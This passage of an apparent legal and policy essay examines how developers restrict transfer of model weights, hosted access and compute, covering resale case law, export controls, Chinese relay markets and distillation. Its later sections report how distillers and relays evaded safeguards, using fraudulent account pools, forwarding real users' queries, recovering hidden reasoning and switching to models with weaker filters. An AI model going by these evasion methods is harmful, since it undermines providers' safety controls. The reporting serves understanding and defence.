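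Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on copyright in weights as of 2026. Recent European rulings instead address whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy. In February, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) listed the case as on appeal. A Munich court reached the opposite result for song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, German law now treats such memorisation as grounds for injunctions and damages. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses the Munich court's preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 on the same subject, which involved the music generator Suno.

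The Munich approach does not give the developer ownership of the weights. If anything, it suggests that a songwriter might be able to sue a person who copies the file when the developer cannot. A developer could try to exploit this by training a model to memorise text the developer wrote, then claiming copyright in that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try, because doing so would endorse the argument that authors are using against it.

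### When a buyer may resell his copy

If a court did find copyright in weights, the logistics company might invoke exhaustion, also called the first-sale rule. Under this rule, a publisher that sells a book can still stop people from printing more copies, but it can't stop the buyer from reselling his. The rule could defeat a ban on resale if the company bought a copy of the weights rather than only a licence.

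The main American case on this point is *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). Timothy Vernor sold used copies of Autodesk's design software on eBay. He had bought some of them from an architecture firm that had upgraded to a newer version and agreed to destroy the old one. The appeals court held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner of the copy, if the software company specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. The architects therefore never owned their copies, so neither they nor Vernor had the right to resell them, even though Vernor had never agreed to Autodesk's terms.

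The word "non-transferable" has some legal force beyond the contract because it helps to make the customer a licensee, which removes the first-sale defence from everyone further down the chain. A developer could use *Vernor* against the trader only if it has copyright in its weights, because Vernor's liability depended on Autodesk's copyright.

Even a customer who owns a downloaded copy may have no legal right to resell it. ReDigi ran an online market for used music files. Its software moved each file to ReDigi's server in small pieces and deleted each piece from the seller's computer as it went, so that two complete copies never existed at once. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York held that the transfer was illegal because the file on the server was a new copy. The first-sale rule permits people to pass on an existing copy but not to make another. On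 this reasoning, the logistics company could perhaps resell a disk it had bought with the weights on it, but it could not resell the weights by sending the file over the internet.

The EU's highest court took a different view of software in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). UsedSoft resold customers' licences for downloaded Oracle programs, although Oracle's terms prohibited transfer. The court held that a customer who pays a one-time fee for permanent use has in effect bought the copy and may resell it even if the licence prohibits resale. The seller must make his own copy unusable when he sells, and he can't split a licence, for example by selling fifteen of its twenty-five seats.

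The ruling requires the seller to end up without a usable copy, just as someone who sells share 417 automatically no longer has it. With weights, this depends on the seller's honesty. The court acknowledged that a software company would have trouble checking whether the seller had kept a usable copy, and suggested technical measures such as product keys. *UsedSoft* rests on a European directive about computer programs, and it is unclear whether weights count as a program. A developer can probably avoid the problem by renting out the weights year by year, as in the $100,000 licence, because the ruling concerned permanent use.

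The US Supreme Court decided in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that selling a patented item ends the patent owner's patent rights in that item, whatever the buyer promised. Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to reuse them or pass them on. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark could sue its customers for breaking their promises, but it could not use its patents against Impression. The court compared Impression to a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which would struggle if every maker of a patented part could sue it.

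*Lexmark* matters most to a developer that sells a machine with the weights inside. The developer could not use a patent to control who later owned the machine, but it could probably stop the owner from making more copies of a patented component. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the same court held that a farmer who bought patented soybeans could eat or resell them but could not grow more seed from them without permission.

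### Terms that follow the file

Land law allows some restrictions to bind later owners despite privity. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), an English court held a later owner of the garden in London's Leicester Square to a promise to keep it free of buildings. He had not made the promise, but he knew about it when he bought the garden. Lawyers call such a restriction a servitude. An open-weight licence is meant to have a similar effect when it requires anyone who passes on the files to include the agreement.

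Courts are much less willing to allow servitudes on goods than on land. Land stays in one place, and a buyer can usually look up the restrictions on it in public records, but the buyer of a second-hand lamp would have to trace all its previous owners to find any restrictions. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) examined software licences in light of traditional legal concerns about servitudes on land, including the cost of finding out what restrictions apply. Christina Mulligan's *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things* (2016) examined the same problem for internet-connected devices.

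Henderson and Lemley observe that where courts have enforced terms against later users of software, the terms generally travelled with a particular object or program and appeared again for each new user. A weights file displays no terms when someone loads it. A developer could ship the weights with a program that prompts every new user to accept the terms, but a trader can discard the program and keep the weights.

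Open-source software licences can be enforced against people who never agreed to a contract, because they make permission to copy conditional. A programmer who ignores the conditions loses that permission and infringes copyright by copying the code. If a developer has no copyright in a model's weights, a person who obtains them needs no such permission to copy them, so a non-transfer clause cannot be enforced this way. The clause may still influence a large company whose lawyers want to avoid a dispute over whether it is enforceable.

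### Secrets shared with customers

For an unreleased model, trade secret law is probably the developer's best tool against the trader. American law protects information that is valuable because other people don't generally know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can share the secret with fifty customers if they all promise to keep it confidential. Anyone who acquires or uses the secret is liable if he knew, or had reason to know, that it came through a breach of confidence. A trader who paid $30,000 for weights that normally cost $100,000 a year, from a company that was not allowed to sell them, would find it hard to claim ignorance. If he didn't know and had no reason to know, the developer can tell him in writing where the file came from, and he may be liable if he keeps using it.

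Henderson and Lemley note that copyright law has not preempted trade secret claims, as it threatens to do with other state-law claims. One reason is that trade secret law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. When a developer shares information widely, its trade secret claim depends on an enforceable contract requiring secrecy. A clause that only calls a licence "non-transferable" may not be enough, so the logistics company's contract should also require the company to keep the weights confidential.

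Trade secret protection largely disappears once the trader posts the file. The logistics company and the trader can still owe damages, but the student has copied something that is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had republished a program for unscrambling DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely to remain a secret. A court order might therefore keep the file secret if it came within the first hour, but not if it came a month later. Open-weight developers have no secret to protect from the start. Meta's position on the first LLaMA was also weak, since its licence let researchers pass copies to one another.

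Anti-hacking law fills only part of the gap. It covers an intruder who breaks into the logistics company's servers, but probably not an employee who had permission to open the file and copied it for a bad reason. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched an official database in exchange for money had not violated the federal hacking statute, because his job gave him access to the database.

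### Buying the company that holds the licence

A person whom the developer has refused to supply can try to buy a company that holds a licence, instead of buying a copy illegally. Suppose the logistics company has 1,000 shares. It cannot sell its licence, but its shareholders can sell 501 shares to the rejected applicant, who then controls how the company uses the model. The company is still the licensee, so on the usual view nobody has assigned the licence. The market in shares that Alchian valued therefore also lets outsiders gain control of the company's rights.

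Whether buying a company breaches a non-transfer clause can depend on how the purchase is structured. In *Cincom Systems v. Novelis* (2009), an internal reorganisation left a software licence with a different company in the same corporate group. The software stayed on the same computer, but an appeals court held that the reorganisation had transferred the licence without permission. Buyers often avoid this with a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer creates an empty company and merges it into the target, so that the target survives and keeps its contracts. A Delaware court decided in *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013) that such a merger did not assign the target's contracts. But in 1991 a federal court in California had treated one as a forbidden transfer of a software licence, so the method carries some risk.

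American courts usually presume that a licensee cannot assign a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence without the owner's consent, even if the contract does not mention assignment. This presumption comes from federal intellectual property law, so it may not apply to weights that have neither copyright nor patent protection. The developer would then have to rely on the wording of its contract.

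The standard remedy is a change-of-control clause, which treats the sale of, say, more than half of the licensee's shares as an assignment or lets the developer cancel the licence if such a sale occurs. It works much like the approval rule in Alchian's partnerships. The clause will not cover every change in who controls the licensee, since an investor with 30% of the shares can sometimes control a company whose other shareholders rarely vote.

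Meta's 700-million-user condition shows how much drafting matters, because it counts users only once, before the model's release. On a literal reading, if a company over the limit later bought a small firm that already had the standard licence, the small firm would keep its rights, because the two were not affiliates at the time of the count. The parent might still need its own licence to use the model itself.

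### Export control of weights

A government can avoid the privity problem by making a transfer illegal for anyone within its reach. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, added closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the items that need an export licence. The addition was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Each strong open release would therefore have freed weaker closed models from the control. This was reasonable, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

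The export control on model weights never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although people often describe the announcement as a repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns chips and access to them through foreign data centres, formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the export classification for model weights.

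As of December 2026, the United States has no general export control specific to weights, but it can still restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including those inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to set interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

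Much of the legal criticism concerned the letter's treatment of hosted access as an export. The case for controlling the weights themselves is stronger. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology under the export rules. Those rules exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Constitutional law may also limit such controls. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they are.

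A letter of this kind also has a limit that resembles privity, because it binds only its recipient. The June letter required one company to get a licence, whereas the repealed rule would have applied to anyone who exported a listed model, including a trader with a stolen copy. If the weights had already reached someone else, the Commerce Department would have had to find that person and send another letter, or rely on its general rules about military and intelligence users.

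## Resale of hosted model access

A large and fairly open trade in hosted access has developed in China, although hosted access should be the easiest of the three things to keep from being resold. The provider keeps the weights, sees every request and can close any account. Its list of accounts works much like the theatre's share register.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models under separate terms for individuals and businesses. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid individuals to share a login or key, make their account available to anyone else, or resell the service. They also allow Anthropic to suspend access at any time without notice. According to an extract on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, business customers may not "resell the Services except as expressly approved by Anthropic" or help anyone else to do so. Anthropic's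 terms for schools use the same wording.

Anthropic needs the exception for approved resale because lawful intermediaries, such as Amazon's cloud business, sell access to Claude. Many other companies build products on Claude. A tutoring company, for example, might send each pupil's question to Claude and display the answer. To Anthropic, this looks much like resale, since one account carries many people's questions. The tutoring company adds its own lessons and exercises, but whether a company adds enough to no longer be a reseller is a matter of degree.

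The terms give customers more rights over the model's answers, which providers call outputs, than over access to the model. Anthropic assigns whatever rights it has in outputs to individual users who comply with its terms, and OpenAI's terms, in the version on Open Casebook, also give the user ownership. A customer can therefore sell a report that Claude wrote for him, but not access to Claude.

### Selling the answers and keeping the account

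Alchian's encyclopedia entry separates the right to a resource's services from the right to exchange the resource itself. A reseller of hosted access keeps the account and sells its services, submitting customers' questions under his own name and passing back the answers. A clause that banned only assignment would not prohibit this, nor would it stop a licensee from serving a model through a website. Anthropic's wording does prohibit this kind of resale, so the difficulty is enforcing it.

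Businesses that resell model access to customers in China are known as relays or "transfer stations". *China's Token Gray Market* (Ahn, 2026), a column for ZDNet Korea, describes servers outside China that pool dozens or hundreds of accounts and forward each customer's request through one of them. Anthropic sees the foreign server and account, but not the person in China. The software is also little evidence of resale. Willison (2026) notes that most relays run on open-source programs that companies can legitimately use to spread their requests over several keys.

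Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that relays often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. The argument that a ban on transfer prevents resale assumes that the reseller holds the right he passes on, which is not true of a thief. The thief also never accepted the terms, so the threat of losing a licence does not deter him.

### The trade in China

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, citing national security. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about thirty tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, found such resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and taking payment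 in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

Nobody knows how large the trade is. Ahn, summarising The Information's reporting, gives an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers. In May, Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* mentioned hundreds of providers. The higher estimate may include people who buy access from one relay and resell it in smaller amounts.

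Providers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. In May, Zilan Qian's study for ChinaTalk found relays selling Claude tokens for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Ahn. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit cost 425 yuan, or about $60.

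These discounts are surprising because smuggled goods normally cost more than goods sold legally. Relays can charge less because much of their supply costs them very little. Ahn lists free trial credits, accounts opened with stolen cards, and $200-a-month subscriptions shared by dozens of people. A provider can sell a flat-rate subscription cheaply because most subscribers leave part of their allowance unused, but a relay can use the account all day. Resale undermines this pricing in the same way that it undermines a university discount when the university resells its access to a bank.

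Relays also make money by cheating their customers, who may order an expensive model and receive answers from a cheap one. Ahn cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. In the audit, a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84. A programmer who wants cheap help with code may still accept the risk.

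Some of the supply may come from ordinary customers with spare capacity. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists resellers of unused quotas among the market's participants, though their share of the trade is unclear. A customer who sells quota he would otherwise waste is in the same position as the holder of an idle chip-hour.

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government has the tools to go after the resellers. Contract law is probably not the best of them, because the account holder may be an invented person and the customer in China has no agreement with Anthropic. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the licence says, but the offender may be in Beijing. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relays a South Korean newspaper's account, adds that some resellers now sign enterprise agreements through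 shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. An American court can reach an American shell company, but the company may have no money to pay damages.

### Passing on ability through distillation

A buyer can also acquire some of a model's abilities and keep them after it stops using the model. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, which may be very different from the teacher's. The developer needs access to the teacher only while it collects the answers, so closing the developer's accounts afterwards doesn't remove the abilities the student has learned. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models this way.

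CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) connects Chinese developers' interest in distillation to American chip controls, which have left them short of computing power. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The September report named seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

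| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two cases show that the transfer can be far removed from any account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediaries such as apps and routing services. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to run its own relay, which offered American models but none of MiniMax's. Ahn, who also recounts these allegations, discloses a business partnership with MiniMax in South Korea. Saved conversations are as easy to copy as weights, so they bring back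 the problem that hosted access was supposed to solve, although they convey only part of what the model can do.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It says it has high confidence in them, and for the February cases it cites IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. *Anthropic Says Chinese Models Leaked Chinese Users' Data* (Caixin, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations by the American government as baseless in fact and law. Just Security notes that in February OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek, and Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

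It is harder to tell how much ability the companies gained, because exchanges range from difficult programming tasks to trivial questions, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research help. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, which can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contain little about either.

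The methods have become harder to spot. In February, Anthropic described huge numbers of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts. By September, it accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude. Because these questions come from real users, they are as varied as any honest customer's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

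That method may have caused the two companies more trouble with the Chinese government than with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the forwarded material included surveillance video from a user it believed to be affiliated with the Chinese military, and data from engineers building a police database. Ahn recounts that China's internet regulator then questioned all seven companies and narrowed its inquiry to Moonshot and DeepSeek. The authorities had largely tolerated Chinese companies' use of American models, but they had strict rules about data leaving the country. They could also visit the companies' offices and question staff, which Anthropic can't do.

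### What closing an account costs a reseller

A relay has no use of its own for an account, so v is zero in the resale condition b > v + qL. If the relay opened the account under a false name, the loss L is little more than the cost of opening another.

Suppose an account earns a relay $5 a day after expenses and costs $20 to replace. The relay makes money as long as the chance of losing the account each day is below 25%, so a provider could close a fifth of the relay's accounts every day without putting it out of business. The table applies some possible countermeasures to these made-up figures.

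| Countermeasure | Daily earnings (b) | Loss on closure (L) | Resale pays if the daily chance of detection (q) is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts one at a time | $5 | $20 | 25% |
| A usage limit that halves earnings | $2.50 | $20 | 12.5% |
| An identity check that makes replacement dearer | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| Closing ten linked accounts when any one is caught | $50 for all ten | $200 for all ten | 2.8% per account |

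Anthropic's experience suggests that L is indeed low. When it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Ahn describes businesses that specialise in replacing closed accounts within 24 hours.

The threat of account closure does little to deter a relay with thousands of false accounts, but it gives a genuine business good reason not to resell its access. A software company whose product depends on Claude could lose all its customers if Anthropic cut it off.

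This makes mistakes harmful. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to resellers, and its detection system catches 90% of resellers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would close 9,000 resellers' accounts and 9,900 honest ones. The honest customers may have little recourse. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude liability for any losses a suspension causes. A company whose key has been stolen may be harmed by both the thief and the closure of its account.

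Closing linked accounts together is the most effective measure in the table, and it requires nothing extra from most honest users. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them individually. In February, shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped it connect DeepSeek's accounts. A relay can respond by making its accounts look less alike, though this presumably raises its costs too. A false link could shut out honest users, even a whole university because of one student.

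Identity checks raise L if the person behind the account is real and can't easily return with a new one. If he can buy another identity, L rises only by its price. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes realistic forged documents and deepfakes that can defeat such checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that some participants may exploit people who provide biometric data, so stricter checks could also increase demand for poor people's biometric data. Honest users have to hand over sensitive documents, and some don't have the right ones. Anthropic limits these burdens by asking for verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

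Usage limits mainly reduce b, because they cap what each account can earn. They work best against shared subscriptions and free credits, where the relay profits from heavy use at a fixed price. They are much less effective against distillation spread over thousands of accounts. A limit strict enough to stop Moonshot's six requests per account per day would make Claude useless to almost everyone, and even a moderate limit hurts programmers who legitimately run it for hours.

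A provider can also make the answers less valuable to a distiller. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover some of the original. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, after safeguards made the attempt less effective. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

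Some safeguards work even when the provider doesn't know who is asking. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

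Filters aren't enough when the same answer could help develop either a medicine or a poison, because the provider needs to know who is asking and why. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. It reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public, so restricting access may help. A relay would also have far fewer accounts to hide among in a small group of approved customers.

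## Resale of chips and rented computing capacity

A customer who resells rented chip time can no longer use it, and a company that sells a chip no longer has it. In this respect, compute is much more like a share in Alchian's theatre than a weights file is, so a ban on transferring compute is easier to enforce.

### Counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power supplies, which is hard to do unnoticed. It is excludable because whoever has the chips can keep other people from using them, and quantifiable because regulators can count the chips and measure their speed. The paper also notes that very few companies can make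 the chips.

A cloud company with 1,000 chips can supply at most 720,000 chip-hours in a thirty-day month, and resale among its customers doesn't raise that limit.

A ban on reselling compute therefore doesn't have to work as well as a ban on passing on weights. If a developer's ban on passing on weights stops 95% of attempts, the other 5% may be enough for anyone who wants the model to get it. If a ban on reselling compute is equally effective, prohibited buyers get roughly 5% of the compute they wanted, which may be too little to train a large model. Someone who needs only a few chips, for example to run a model they have already stolen, is much harder to stop.

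Chips are also easier to detect in large numbers. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a server with eight chips fits in a van. Even an exact count of the chips in a data centre doesn't show whose programs they are running.

### From the chipmaker to the subtenant

A chip usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each company has different ways to control what happens to the chip next.

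| Transfer | What the recipient gets | What can restrict passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker to server seller | Chips | The sales contract, export law and the threat of refusing later orders |
| Server seller to cloud company | Servers, usually outright | The same three, since the seller has no login to close |
| Cloud company to tenant | A login for a stated amount of capacity | The rental contract, identity checks, export law and closing the login |
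| Tenant to subtenant | Use of some of the tenant's capacity | The tenant's own contract, or the cloud company closing the tenant's login |

The first two transfers are the hardest to reverse. After an outright sale, exhaustion prevents the chipmaker from using its patents to control who owns the chip next. It can still sue a buyer that breaks a contract, but the threat of cutting off future chips is probably the stronger deterrent. A cloud company that plans to buy $500 million of servers next year would put that purchase at risk by shipping this year's servers to a forbidden customer, but the threat has little effect on a trading company that intends to make one large purchase and close down.

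Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, the sums involved are far larger than most penalties a seller could credibly threaten in a sales contract.

An owner can keep more control by leasing the hardware. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this with Outposts, servers it installs in customers' buildings. Under the AWS Service Terms (2026), Amazon keeps ownership and any attempt by the customer to transfer the equipment is void. Normally, only people Amazon has approved may move or repair it. Amazon may also inspect the equipment, and may remove it if the customer breaks the terms. The servers may contain tamper monitoring. A chipmaker could try something similar, but it would have to finance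 the hardware and inspect buildings all over the world.

Companies often rent computing capacity in order to pass it on. A company that rents chips to run a chatbot, for example, gives thousands of strangers indirect use of them. Amazon doesn't try to approve each of these users. Its customer agreement makes the customer responsible for its end users and requires it to cut off any user it knows is violating the agreement. Amazon also consents in advance to the assignment of an entire account from one company to another if the companies meet its conditions.

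A cloud company therefore knows a lot about its tenant and much less about the subtenant. If it discovers that the tenant has sublet the chips, it can cut off the subtenant immediately by closing the tenant's login, even though it has no contract with the subtenant.

### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, American export law covered the movement of chips but largely did not cover their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that supplying cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access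 a path of least resistance for companies seeking to get around the limits on physical exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The bureau decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

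According to Morrison Foerster, computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the 10^26 at which the repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A small Chinese tenant could therefore stay under the threshold, but one training a frontier model in a single place could not.

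Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. The company would have 3,500 chips, but no operator would be above the threshold. Training one model across the five sites would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily use the chips to serve a finished model to customers.

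The rule governs who receives the service, regardless of who owns the chips. A European company that owns its data centre outright and never moves a server still needs a licence if it starts supplying significant compute to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. The restriction therefore binds a second-hand buyer who never agreed to it, much as a servitude binds later owners of land. A stranger with a copied weights file, by contrast, can often escape restrictions because he never agreed to them.

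The rule is also narrower than an ordinary non-transfer clause. The operator may rent to a German bank, and the rule does not stop that bank from subletting to a French one. In Rose-Ackerman's terms, the rule mainly restricts who may hold the right, and transfers matter because they might give it to someone barred from holding it.

Subtenants are a weak point in the rule. It covers indirect as well as direct access, and it requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those checks should expose a shell company with a Chinese parent, but they are less likely to expose a Singaporean-owned start-up that has agreed to let a Chinese laboratory use its chips. The licence requirement for new shipments depends on what the exporter knows, so it matters a great deal how many questions the bureau expects exporters to ask.

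Data centres already supplying significant compute to these companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports to them, a threat that a chipmaker can also make. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

The bureau now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. This part of the rule covers only physical shipments, and remote access to chips falls under the test for significant compute.

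Chips that the United States does allow into China can come with similar conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required buyers to screen remote users and block unauthorised ones. It also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. Without that power, the bureau has to regulate the service through its authority over the chip.

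### Conditions that sellers add

Private companies have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that some sellers of Nvidia's chips now refuse to supply a cloud company if it will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

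| Source of the limit | Capacity that may go to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's earlier condition | Up to half of the customer's chips |
| November 2026 rule | Up to 12 million units of processing performance without a licence, more with one |
| Some sellers' reported condition | None |

Nvidia's condition alone would let a cloud company with 10,000 H100s rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies. Under the rule, it could rent them only about 760 before it needed a licence. A seller that forbids all such rentals gives up some lawful business, but it doesn't have to work out the limit or trust its customer to count the chips properly. It also avoids having to explain to the government why it supplied a company that later broke the rule.

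A seller can't monitor its customers' tenants any better than the government can, and perhaps does it worse. If it learns of a breach, its main sanction is to stop supplying the customer, so the zero limit's effectiveness depends on how much the customer needs more chips.

Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. The rule may not be the only reason, since rental prices also respond to new supply, but the timing and the number of chips for sale suggest that it contributed.

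Here the freedom to resell chips probably helps the government. An operator that planned to serve Chinese companies can sell its B300s to someone with permitted customers and recover much of its money. If nobody were allowed to resell chips, the operator would have to leave them idle or break the rule.

The fall in rents, by contrast, makes breaking the rule more profitable. If a forbidden customer offers $6 for an hour on a chip and permitted customers pay $5, the operator gains $1 by breaking the rule, so an expected penalty of a little over $1 an hour is enough to deter him. If the lawful rent drops by 7%, to $4.65, and the forbidden customer still offers $6, he gains $1.35. To deter him, the penalty then has to be 35% larger, or the bureau has to catch offenders 35% more often.

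### Amazon's market for spare reservations

Customers often have to commit to capacity before they know how much they will need. When their plans change, they want to sell the capacity they don't need. Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024) described how the price of renting an H100 had fallen from as much as $8 an hour to about $2, partly because companies were reselling reserved time they no longer used.

Amazon has for years run an official market for one kind of reservation, the Reserved Instance, which is a long-term commitment to pay for a rented server in return for a lower price than the hourly rate. According to AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace*, the seller lists a Reserved Instance with an asking price, and Amazon matches it with a buyer, starting with the cheapest offer in each group. Amazon collects the payment, keeps 12% and transfers ownership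 to the buyer. A seller who leaves the server running pays the full hourly price from then on.

A reservation on this market works almost exactly like a share on a company's register, because Amazon records who owns it and can decide which transfers to recognise.

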